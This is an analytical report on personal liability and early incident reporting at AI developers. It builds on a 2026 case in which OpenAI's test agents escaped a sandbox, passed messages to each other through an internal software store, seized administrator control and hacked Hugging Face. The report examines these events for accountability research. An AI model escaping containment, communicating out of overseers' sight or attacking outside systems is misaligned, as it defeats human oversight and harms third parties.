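# Personal liability and early incident reporting by staff of AI developers

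## Early reports of AI incidents and the people who could make them

An AI incident is an event, in testing or in use, in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit set by its developer. The developer's staff are usually the first people able to see one. Personal liability is their legal responsibility as individuals, which can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or, in extreme cases, prosecution. It is part of their personal exposure, which is everything they could lose over an incident or over reporting it, including their job, company shares, reputation and liberty. Lawmakers and employers can raise or lower this exposure, which may lead staff to report sooner, later or not at all.

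An early report is one that arrives while somebody can still prevent or reduce the harm, which is when a report is most useful. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, give staff a chance to report a problem before it hurts anyone. If an AI system tries to get past a barrier and fails, for example, the developer can learn about the weak spot, provided that the person who saw the attempt mentions it.

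An early report could come from a researcher reading the output of a training run, an on-call engineer alerted by an automatic monitor, or the security staff who investigate the alert. It could also come from contractors, who are employed by another firm and do some of the same work but often see only part of it. Managers, who run the schedule and can usually stop a test, could also report an incident. So could executives, who decide how much time and money go into safeguards and what the company tells outsiders.

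News of an incident has to pass through several of these people, and it can stall with any of them. Whoever sees the event must first recognise it as more than a glitch, then make an internal report, which means telling someone inside the company who has the power to act. The person who receives the report decides whether to stop the system and whom else to tell. Disclosure, which means telling a regulator, an affected outsider or the public, normally comes last and from the company, though an employee can also disclose alone.

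### The OpenAI–Hugging Face case

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its newest models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that was meant to keep them off the open internet. It had also switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, to look for answers to their test. OpenAI gave the following dates in its technical report, published on 26 August.

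| Date (2026) | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew what |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet during training. They are also leaving each other messages in a shared internal software store. | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and sees forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity inside the research network. | On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop. |
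| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the software store, and OpenAI rebuilds it. | Responders find that agents had taken administrator control. The leaders of the response do not know about the message board. |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes. Within about a day agents are on the internet again. | OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed. |
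| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent attacked it. | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert about OpenAI's internal systems. | Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They see no link to Hugging Face yet. |
| 20 July | Credentials that OpenAI finds among the agents' files match ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. | Responders make the connection and tell Hugging Face. |
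| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the break-in. | The public now knows too. |

The first observation came 46 days before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it. An internal report in either period would have been early for Hugging Face. By 20 July, a report could help only with the cleanup. The events began with a near miss on 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to get around the block on internet access. The behaviour the internal team saw later that month was already an incident because agents had broken a limit, even if nobody yet knew of any harm.

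The delay may have affected the agents' later behavior. OpenAI found that the agents that set up a new message board in July had trained during the weeks when they had access to the old board and the forbidden internet connection.

The events from 27 June to 5 July are the most relevant to reporting. The on-call staff who investigated the June alert found that agents were using the software store as a message board. The store failed late on 4 July, a week after that alert. A different alert went off the next day, and the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They closed the holes they could see, and testing resumed. One internal team at OpenAI and the on-call staff both knew about the message board, but the people in charge of the response had not learned of it from either group.

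OpenAI accepts part of this. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers published the same day as the technical report, the company conceded that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident, and that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response. The technical report uses "could". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, seized on that word with some reason, since "should" comes close to admitting a duty, while "could" admits only that an earlier response was possible.

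Neither text explains what the team did in late May with what it had seen. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That scope excludes both the May observation and the June decision.

In July, reporters had pieced together an account from unnamed sources and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, that differs from OpenAI's in a few places. According to Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the two companies first communicated on or around 20 July. OpenAI says 17 July, but by its own account that was a customer's enquiry, made before it knew of its own part in the incident, so the two accounts differ less than the dates suggest. Reuters' sources said that staff spotted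 clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18–19 July, but Reuters could not establish what had led them to check the logs. OpenAI says it was the automatic alert of 19 July.

The accounts differ more on how long the warning signs had been there. Reuters dated the escape attempt to about 9 July and reported that OpenAI took at least a week to realise its agent was responsible, though Reuters's sources also described strange behaviour in earlier tests. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not describe any when asked. A month later, OpenAI itself moved the first sighting back to May, which makes its own account the more damaging of the two. OpenAI had presented itself more favourably in its first public statement on 21 July, writing that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). That fairly describes the 19 July alert,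 but by then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, stopped it and published the news.

### Four failures, and what personal liability could change

"OpenAI was slow" covers several different failures, and a rule about personal liability would not touch them all equally.

Sometimes an incident goes unreported because nobody notices it, and that seems to have been the problem from 8 to 19 July. OpenAI had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that the monitoring it had in place by August would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. Four people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that it often runs several tests at once, at high speed, and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. Threatening engineers with fines does not give them time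 to read the logs. Liability could extend to the manager who decides where the monitors run, but it would need careful drafting, because holding people liable only for what they knew would give them a reason to avoid finding out.

In other cases, someone notices an incident but the news stays within their team. The late-May observation looks like one of these, although OpenAI has not said whether the team told anyone. A legal deadline for telling a regulator does little good if nobody outside the team knows about the incident. Personal liability could matter most in these cases, because one person or a handful of people decide whether to speak. It could lead engineers to report an incident if they expect a penalty for silence, or to quietly patch the flaw that let the agents out if they expect to be blamed for it.

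No published account shows that fear of liability kept the team quiet, and more ordinary explanations fit at least as well. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, an OpenAI employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. If staff saw escapes as routine repair work, they may not have thought to report this one. OpenAI began only after the incident to define which model behaviour staff must escalate, which cannot have helped.

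The June alert is harder to classify. The on-call staff investigated, understood a good deal of what they found and made a judgement that turned out badly. Nothing suggests that they hid anything, but what they learned about the message board did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. A lawmaker would have to choose between penalising the judgement and penalising the failure to pass on the facts. If staff can lose their jobs over an honest mistake, the next person on call has a reason to hide the alert. A penalty for not passing on the facts carries less of that risk.

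Other reports reach the right people but change nothing. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published on 29 September, describes two employees who emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper had seen the messages. The two employees said that no extra security measures followed.

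The two were warning of a hazard, not reporting a particular incident, but they did so in writing, in good time and to people who could act. OpenAI's own finding about the monitors it had left off suggests that they had identified the right weakness. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues, though he acknowledged "a need to move faster". Whether such channels existed does not matter here, because the two had already delivered their warning.

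A penalty for silence would not have helped either, because nobody was silent, and stronger protection would at most have helped the two take their warning outside the company. At this stage, the personal liability that matters is that of the executives. If a named executive were personally liable for setting aside a written warning, he or she would have to weigh that liability against a release date. Such a rule could have applied to the company's president and its chief information security officer, who, employees told The New York Times, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security.

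A company can also deal with an incident and keep it to itself. Once OpenAI had made the connection to Hugging Face, however, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. California alleges that OpenAI has been much less open about other incidents. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes an admission by OpenAI that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that, by the state's count, OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public.

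That gap is the strongest sign of non-disclosure in the whole affair, but the 80-odd cases are losses of control that OpenAI itself counted, not confirmed attacks on outsiders, and no court has yet tested the state's claims. One of these is that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, whereas OpenAI's technical report puts the internal alert of 19 July first. OpenAI replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It has a point about the other labs, since Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the break-in that their models had hacked real systems during testing (Sabin, *OpenAI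 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

In its lawsuit, California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Proof of this would be the closest thing so far to evidence that personal risk kept people at OpenAI quiet.

When a company withholds what it knows, the outcome depends mostly on the risk executives run by withholding it and the risk an employee runs by going to a regulator alone, and little on the engineer's liability for the original mistake. California's suit does not yet put pressure on any individual executive. Its named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported, plus 100 placeholders for parties the state may name later. The state is seeking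 $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But the state may well count violations differently, and it is also seeking the profits from the practices it challenges.

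## What managers and staff risk today, whether they report or stay silent

An engineer at an AI developer who sees an incident and tells nobody runs almost no legal risk today, but one who reports it can lose a job, a visa and a good deal of money, at least if the report is unwelcome. Silence is riskier for directors and senior officers, because company law gives them duties that engineers do not have. The table gives the main risks for five roles under current US law.

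| Role | What reporting can cost | What silence can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Job, unvested shares and, for some, a visa; blame for the mistake itself | Usually nothing in law; dismissal if company rules required a report; prosecution for active concealment, such as deleting logs to mislead investigators |
| Manager | The same, plus a missed release date and a written record of what he or she knew | Dismissal if the silence comes out; in principle, a negligence claim for letting a dangerous test run on |
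| Security chief | Standing with other executives; a record of weaknesses in his or her own department | A shareholder suit for ignoring warning signs; prosecution for misleading the authorities, as happened to Uber's former security chief |
| Executive | A delayed product, a lower share price, lawsuits that use the report against the company | Shareholder suits; fraud claims over statements to investors; a place among the defendants when a state sues |
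| Director | Conflict with management, perhaps the board seat; a warning on file that the board must then act on | A shareholder suit for failing to oversee the company |

These risks vary widely in likelihood and timing. An employer can dismiss an engineer within hours. A shareholder suit against a director takes years and usually fails, and an insurer usually pays if it succeeds.

### Jobs, shares and visas

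Staff at AI developers receive much of their pay as company shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, over several years. Anyone who leaves normally forfeits their unvested shares. A well-paid engineer who is dismissed can therefore lose shares worth more than a year's salary, on top of their regular pay.

OpenAI once threatened to cancel the vested shares of departing staff who would not sign exit papers containing a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher there, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, and he refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After the news site Vox published the terms that May, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and it released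 most former staff from the clause.

Kokotajlo was not reporting an incident, and OpenAI did not carry out the threat. But until May 2024 everyone who left had to assume it might, and the papers also forbade them to mention the clause. Nobody knows, and probably nobody ever will, how many people kept a safety concern to themselves because of the clause.

Confidentiality agreements are broader than non-disparagement clauses because they forbid staff to share company information even when it isn't critical of the company. Whistleblower statutes override both in some cases. Neither normally stops an employee from reporting a concern internally, but doing so may not always be safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's safety research, said in 2024 that the company had formally warned him after he shared a memo about weak security with board members, and later told him that the memo was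 one reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal and accused him of leaking information. Outsiders cannot determine which account is right, and his colleagues had to decide what to do with their own memos without knowing either.

Reporting is riskier for staff whose immigration status depends on their job. An engineer in the US on an H-1B, a common work visa, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A citizen who is fired for reporting has no such deadline.

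### Reports as evidence

In a lawsuit, the other side can usually demand a company's internal reports. Companies try to limit this by sending sensitive reports through their lawyers, because attorney–client privilege protects messages that seek legal advice. The privilege does not protect the facts in those messages, and courts interpret it narrowly. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a theft of customer data, even though the bank had arranged the work through its lawyers.

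The published accounts of the Hugging Face break-in suggest how such documents look to a prosecutor. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout these long accounts would make them read like an indictment containing the defendant's confession (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

An indictment of anyone at OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face would be weak. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI and privacy, was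 less sure, arguing that only the first company to suffer such an escape can plausibly plead ignorance, because by the third or fourth the industry knows what its agents can do.

If courts agree with Kajunju, every internal report of an escape will make the next escape easier to prosecute, because it will help prove what the company knew. A manager who understands this has a reason to ask staff to phone instead of writing a report, and the next shift is much less likely to learn of an escape reported by phone.

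For the person who sends it, however, a written report can be the best protection available. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring can prove that they raised the problem, and the executives can no longer deny that they were told. The emails shifted exposure to liability from the people who saw the problem to the people who could fix it. That is roughly where a lawmaker would want it, but it also means that the person who receives a report may have the most reason to resent it.

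### Lawsuits against individuals

An outsider harmed by an AI system can sue the engineer or manager whose carelessness caused the harm. In practice, plaintiffs sue the employer, which is liable for what its staff do at work and has far more money. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) quotes Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, as saying at a panel discussion, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who built, altered or ran an AI system from defending a lawsuit by blaming the system for acting on its own, PYMNTS reported.

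Chief executives are the most likely exception. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright. The firm expects other states to draft similar suits. Florida is asking for a temporary injunction that would include a ban on developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Such an order would hurt the company far more than it would hurt Altman's personal finances. Still, Florida has gone further than California, whose suit names no executive.

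Directors and senior officers also risk being sued by shareholders on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware ruling that later courts have built on, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for informing them of serious problems, or if they have one and consciously ignore what they learn from it.

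The standard is hard to meet, because the shareholders must show bad faith and not just carelessness. They can meet it when a board has no system at all for monitoring the company's most important risk. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no rule requiring management to tell it about bad test results. An AI developer's board would look similar if it had no regular way of hearing about escaped agents.

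In 2023 a Delaware judge extended the duty to officers, in a case against McDonald's former head of human resources over sexual harassment at the company. The judge held that officers must gather information within their own area and pass serious warning signs up to the chief executive or the board. Officers too are liable only if they act in bad faith, and the judge dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors a few weeks later. Even so, the ruling is the nearest thing in current US law to a personal duty to report internally. A security chief who is an officer and who deliberately kept the board from learning of an escape could breach that duty.

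The duty would not have applied to the staff who handled OpenAI's June alert, who were probably too junior to count as officers. It also doesn't help Hugging Face, because officers owe it to their own company and its shareholders.

Securities law adds a risk for anybody who makes statements to investors. An executive who tells them that test systems are secure, while knowing that AI agents keep escaping from those systems, may commit fraud, even if the company is private. The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought a similar case against the security chief of the software firm SolarWinds and dropped it in 2025. Saying nothing is safer than saying something false, unless the silence makes an earlier statement misleading. Lawyers therefore tend to advise executives to say as little as possible after an incident.

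### Who pays in the end

Most of the money in these cases does not come from individuals. An indemnity is a company's promise to cover someone's legal costs and losses. Delaware lets companies indemnify directors, officers and employees whom outsiders sue, if they acted in good faith. California, where many AI developers have their offices, goes further and requires employers to cover losses that staff incur by doing their jobs. That includes losses from following an unlawful instruction, unless the employee believed at the time that it was unlawful.

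In a shareholder suit, however, it would make little sense for a company to collect damages from a director and then hand them back, and Delaware mostly forbids it. Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance to pay when they cannot. After two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people, Boeing's directors settled a *Caremark* suit for $237.5 million in 2021, and insurers paid all of it.

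Insurance policies normally exclude deliberate fraud once a court has established it, and insurance cannot spare anyone a prison sentence. In other cases, a civil suit mainly takes up the individual's time, causes worry and damages their reputation. These harms are real, but they do not grow with the size of the damages. A rule that threatens managers with large fines will do less than its drafters expect if the company can reimburse them. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, addresses this by forbidding companies to pay fines imposed on their staff.

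Indemnities also matter to engineers who face no risk of a fine. The company usually chooses and pays the lawyer, at least at first, which may be awkward for an engineer whose account of an incident differs from the company's. Letting the employee choose a separate lawyer at the company's expense would be a cheap improvement.

### AI laws fine companies, and some bills would go further

The main laws written for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, do little to change this. Their penalties fall on the developer, not on an engineer, manager or chief executive who fails to report an incident. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and sets a penalty for large developers of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million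 for later ones. In the European Union, the AI Act's fines for makers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would follow that pattern for reporting but not for disobedience. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident, which includes loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation. If the 72 hours had started with the OpenAI internal team's observation in late May, the company would have been about 53 days late when it went public on 21 July. The maximum penalty would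 then have been roughly $53 million, far more than the $400,000 that a cautious count gives in California's suit. Whether that penalty would apply depends on whether a team's knowledge counts as the developer's, which the bill's definitions leave open.

Prison is possible only when an emergency order is violated. The commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who willfully violates such an order, or who "willfully directs, induces, or procures" a violation, could get up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A civil penalty of up to $10 million a day also extends to anyone who knows of the order and helps the developer break it. On its face, that could include an engineer who restarts a suspended training run on a manager's instructions. An executive who hides an incident before any order exists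 would face no personal penalty under either provision.

Neither provision treats a prompt report as a defence or stops prosecutors from using it as evidence. The arrangement for the states makes this worse, because a state attorney general could sue for late reporting only after signing up to receive incident reports. The officials who read a developer's reports would therefore be the same ones who can take it to court. Daily penalties would lead a developer that expects to get caught to report, since the total grows with each day of silence, but they would give little reason to report to one that expects to get away with it.

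The bill is at an early stage. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the bill passes, it would displace state rules on incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the laws affected as SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois statute, SB 315.

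Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change hacking law. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and still failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The "had reason to know" standard would take away much of the benefit of staying ignorant. The bill would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.

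The two senators describe the bill's reach differently. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". Hawley, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, spoke of making corporations liable and letting prosecutors charge companies. How far down the hierarchy the bill could reach will depend on how it defines a developer. Neither account mentions any credit for prompt reporting. An engineer's warning that an agent can break into other systems would be direct proof that the company knew. The warning would help the company's defence if it then fixed the safeguards, and the prosecution if it did not. That gives executives a sensible incentive to fix them, provided it does not lead them to discourage the warning. The senators announced the bill on 1 October, and on 9 November Dickinson Wright still described it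 as announced. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation.

The harshest penalties are in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Any person who violates or tries to get around a ban on superintelligence or a pause on advanced AI development would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Individuals could be punished for building the system, but not for keeping quiet about it. The proposal's summary offers no leniency to someone who reports.

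That omission could matter more here than in the other bills. The definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An engineer who reported that a model met this definition would be reporting a crime he or she might have taken part in. Accounts of the proposal's status conflict. In mid-September it had not yet been formally introduced, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* later described it as introduced.

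Other proposals in Congress would make it easier to sue companies but would not target individuals. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would let people bring product liability claims against AI companies, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Hawley's office. A House Democrat has since proposed a draft with a similar aim, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

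In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers of frontier models from liability for the most severe harms, such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published reports on its safety practices. SB 3444 is separate from SB 315, the Illinois statute that the FRONTIER Act would displace.

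A liability shield like this could help early reporting a little, since a company with less to lose in court has less reason to fear that its own documents will be used against it. But SB 3444 ties the protection to reports that a developer publishes in advance, regardless of how it responds to an incident. A company could keep the shield whether it called the regulator within an hour or told nobody for a month.

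## How to work out whether a person will report, and when

Take an engineer who sees an incident and had some part in causing it. Reporting will damage the engineer's standing with colleagues and managers (R) and bring sanctions for his or her own part (S). Silence costs nothing unless somebody finds out. If the chance of that is q, and the penalty at that point is P, silence costs q × P on average. A person who weighs only these costs will report if

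R + S < q × P

Suppose that R is 30, S is 50, q is 0.2 and P is 200. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The engineer expects to lose 80 by reporting and 40 by staying silent, and so says nothing.

A lawmaker might respond by doubling every penalty, which raises S to 100 and P to 400. The engineer now expects to lose 130 by reporting and 80 by staying silent, so the gap in favour of silence has grown from 40 to 50. The gap grows because S is certain for an engineer who reports, while P has only a one in five chance of falling on one who stays silent. Doubling the penalties backfires whenever S is larger than q × P. If the chance of discovery were 0.3, doubling them would instead narrow the gap from 20 to 10. Harsher liability is therefore most likely to backfire at companies that rarely catch staff who stay silent.

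Removing the sanction S makes reporting the better choice, with a loss of 30 against 40 for silence. A waiver of sanction removes S by promising not to punish the reporter for the reported mistake, within stated limits. Without a waiver, the company would have to more than double the chance of discovery, to above 0.4, or the lawmaker would have to raise the penalty P above 400 without raising S. Raising P alone means punishing silence separately from the original mistake, and it fails if an insurer or employer pays the penalty.

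All of these are the engineer's own estimates, so a waiver does not change S if staff have not heard of it or do not believe it.

### Waiting for the problem to go away

The engineer can also wait and see. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the problem goes away, perhaps because the test ends or a colleague fixes it, and that nobody then asks about it. If it persists, the engineer reports it and takes the full loss of 80. The expected loss from waiting is 0.4 × 80 = 32, which is less than the 40 from never reporting or the 80 from reporting immediately, so the engineer waits.

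Someone who preferred silence at the start may report later, because a problem that persists is easier to discover. If only persistent problems are discovered, a 20% overall chance of discovery rises to 50% once the problem has persisted. The expected loss from silence is then 100, compared with 80 from reporting, so the person does better to report. By then, the report may be too late to prevent the harm.

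A waiver that covers only prompt reports lowers the engineer's loss from reporting now to 30, compared with 32 from waiting. The engineer therefore reports now, but small changes in these figures can reverse that choice.

| Rule or circumstances | Report now | Wait, then report if it persists | Never report | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiver | 80 | 32 | 40 | Wait |
| Waiver for prompt reports only | 30 | 32 | 40 | Report now |
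| Same waiver, but a 70% chance that the problem resolves itself | 30 | 24 | 30 | Wait |
| Same waiver, but R is 40 | 40 | 36 | 40 | Wait |
| Waiver for reports at any time | 30 | 12 | 40 | Wait |
| Prompt waiver, plus a penalty of 10 for a late report | 30 | 36 | 40 | Report now |
| Prompt waiver, plus a 10% chance that a monitor exposes the engineer during the wait | 30 | 49 | 56 | Report now |

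An engineer loses less by waiting under a waiver with no time limit than under any other rule in the table. Such a waiver would probably produce more reports in the end, but not early ones. Adding a small penalty for lateness to the prompt waiver gives prompt reporting some margin over waiting. If the penalty were above 20, however, a late report would bring a greater loss than the 100 from staying silent at that point, and an engineer who had already waited would never report. Monitoring is safer in this respect because it makes waiting risky without increasing the loss from a late report.

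Some evidence for both S and the timing effect comes from software projects. For *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (2008), Park, Im and Keil ran a laboratory experiment on people's reluctance to report bad news about a troubled project. Who was at fault affected people's willingness to report. The results suggest that a client's employee may be more likely to speak up when an outside vendor is to blame, provided the vendor cannot completely hide the problem. Urgency had only an indirect effect, but the researchers think managers could get more reports by stressing how little time is left to fix a defect.

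### The economics of confessing

The basic condition is a version of one in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). In their model, people choose whether to commit a harmful act, and an authority examines some of them at random. Anyone it catches pays a large sanction, while anyone who confesses pays a smaller one for certain and is not examined. A guilty person confesses if the smaller sanction is no more than the large one multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The model does not include damage to the person's standing.

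Kaplow and Shavell's main result is that the authority should set the penalty for confessing equal to the expected penalty for staying silent, which is 40 in the example. Offenders then expect to pay as much as they did before, so the offer does not encourage the harmful act. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine people who confess. People who dislike risk would pay a little more than 40 to avoid the gamble of staying silent.

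An engineer who loses 30 in standing by reporting is better off staying silent if the sanction, S, is above 10. If the only choice were to report now or never, cutting S from 50 to 10 would be enough. But the engineer can also wait, at a loss of 32, so the sanction for reporting now can be no more than 2. The case for a nearly complete waiver therefore rests on damaged standing and the option to wait, neither of which is in the model.

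Kaplow and Shavell also show that the discount for confessing should be large when the authorities have little evidence and small once they have a lot. With a penalty of 200, the discount should be 160 when the chance of getting caught is 20%, and 40 when the chance is 80%. This also supports a waiver that expires, although the offender in their model chooses only once and cannot wait.

They offer several reasons why people stay silent in practice. The discount may be too small, or people may underestimate the penalty or not realise that they have done anything wrong. Some also know that they are unlikely to be caught, such as an engineer who knows which tests run without monitors. Poor investigations also discourage reporting. If investigators wrongly clear a quarter of the guilty people they examine, the expected penalty for staying silent falls from 40 to 30, and even a full waiver gives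 the engineer no reason to prefer reporting.

Kaplow and Shavell's model is mostly about saving enforcement costs. They mention early repair only in a footnote, saying that prompt news of a toxic spill may help limit the damage. The economist Robert Innes built a model around repair in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999), in which a polluter can clean up after a violation. Without self-reporting, polluters clean up only if the authority catches them, but those who report always clean up.

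If the authority catches one violator in five, self-reporting raises the share of violations that get repaired from 20% to 100%. Suppose each repair costs 100 and prevents harm worth 500. Society then gains 400 from each violation that would otherwise have gone unrepaired, or an average of 320 across all violations. A lawmaker could reasonably accept slightly weaker deterrence in return for that gain. Innes later added that offenders who intend to report have no reason to spend money on avoiding detection, which for an AI developer would mean fewer deleted logs.

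However, the polluter in Innes's analysis carries out the repair, while an engineer often has no power to stop a training run or warn another company. The benefit of reporting then depends on what the recipient does, as the two OpenAI employees found when they warned executives about poor monitoring.

### A manager with a launch bonus

Unlike these two models, *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (Angelucci and Han, 2015) includes an employer who sets the offender's pay. The employee can skip time-consuming safety rules, which makes an accident more likely, and can confess before any accident happens. The authority investigates only companies that have had an accident. An employer who wants staff to follow the rules may pay them extra when no accident occurs. This discourages employees from breaking the rules, but it gives those who have already broken them a reason to keep quiet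 and hope no accident happens, because confessing would cost them the extra pay.

A launch bonus can also keep a manager silent. Suppose that a waiver has removed S, but reporting would delay the launch and forfeit a bonus of 50. The manager would lose 80 by reporting, 30 in standing and 50 in bonus. The expected loss from silence is 50, which is 40 plus 10 for a one-in-five chance of losing the bonus. The manager therefore stays silent despite the waiver, and would do the same for any bonus above 12.5. A company could avoid this by paying the bonus even when the manager's own report delays the launch.

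An employer can also promise to cover the penalty if the employee keeps quiet and gets caught. If it covers half of the 200, silence costs the employee only 20, and the waiver is no longer enough to make them report. Angelucci and Han's model allows for such promises. If employees are indifferent to risk, the best policy in the model is still a full amnesty for the individual and only a partial reduction in the company's penalty. This makes tolerating misconduct more costly for employers, so more of them choose to prevent it.

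This answers the worry that amnesty encourages carelessness, but only where employers respond as the model predicts. The model assumes employers know how much each employee gains by breaking the rules, which is hard to know for a company running many tests at once.

### Several witnesses

With the waiver in place and no option to wait, a lone witness reports, because they would lose 30 by reporting and 40 by staying silent. If several people saw the incident and one report would spare them all the penalty for silence, each would rather someone else reported and took the loss of 30. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

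A witness in this position is undecided when the 30 that reporting costs equals 40 times the chance that nobody else reports. That chance must therefore be 75%. With two witnesses, each stays silent 75% of the time and reports 25% of the time. With more witnesses, all the others together must stay silent 75% of the time, so each of them has to report less often. For n witnesses, the formula in Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, gives each a probability of reporting of

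1 − (30/40)^(1/(n−1))

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness reports | Chance that anyone reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 44% |
| 5 | 7% | 30% |
| 10 | 3% | 27% |

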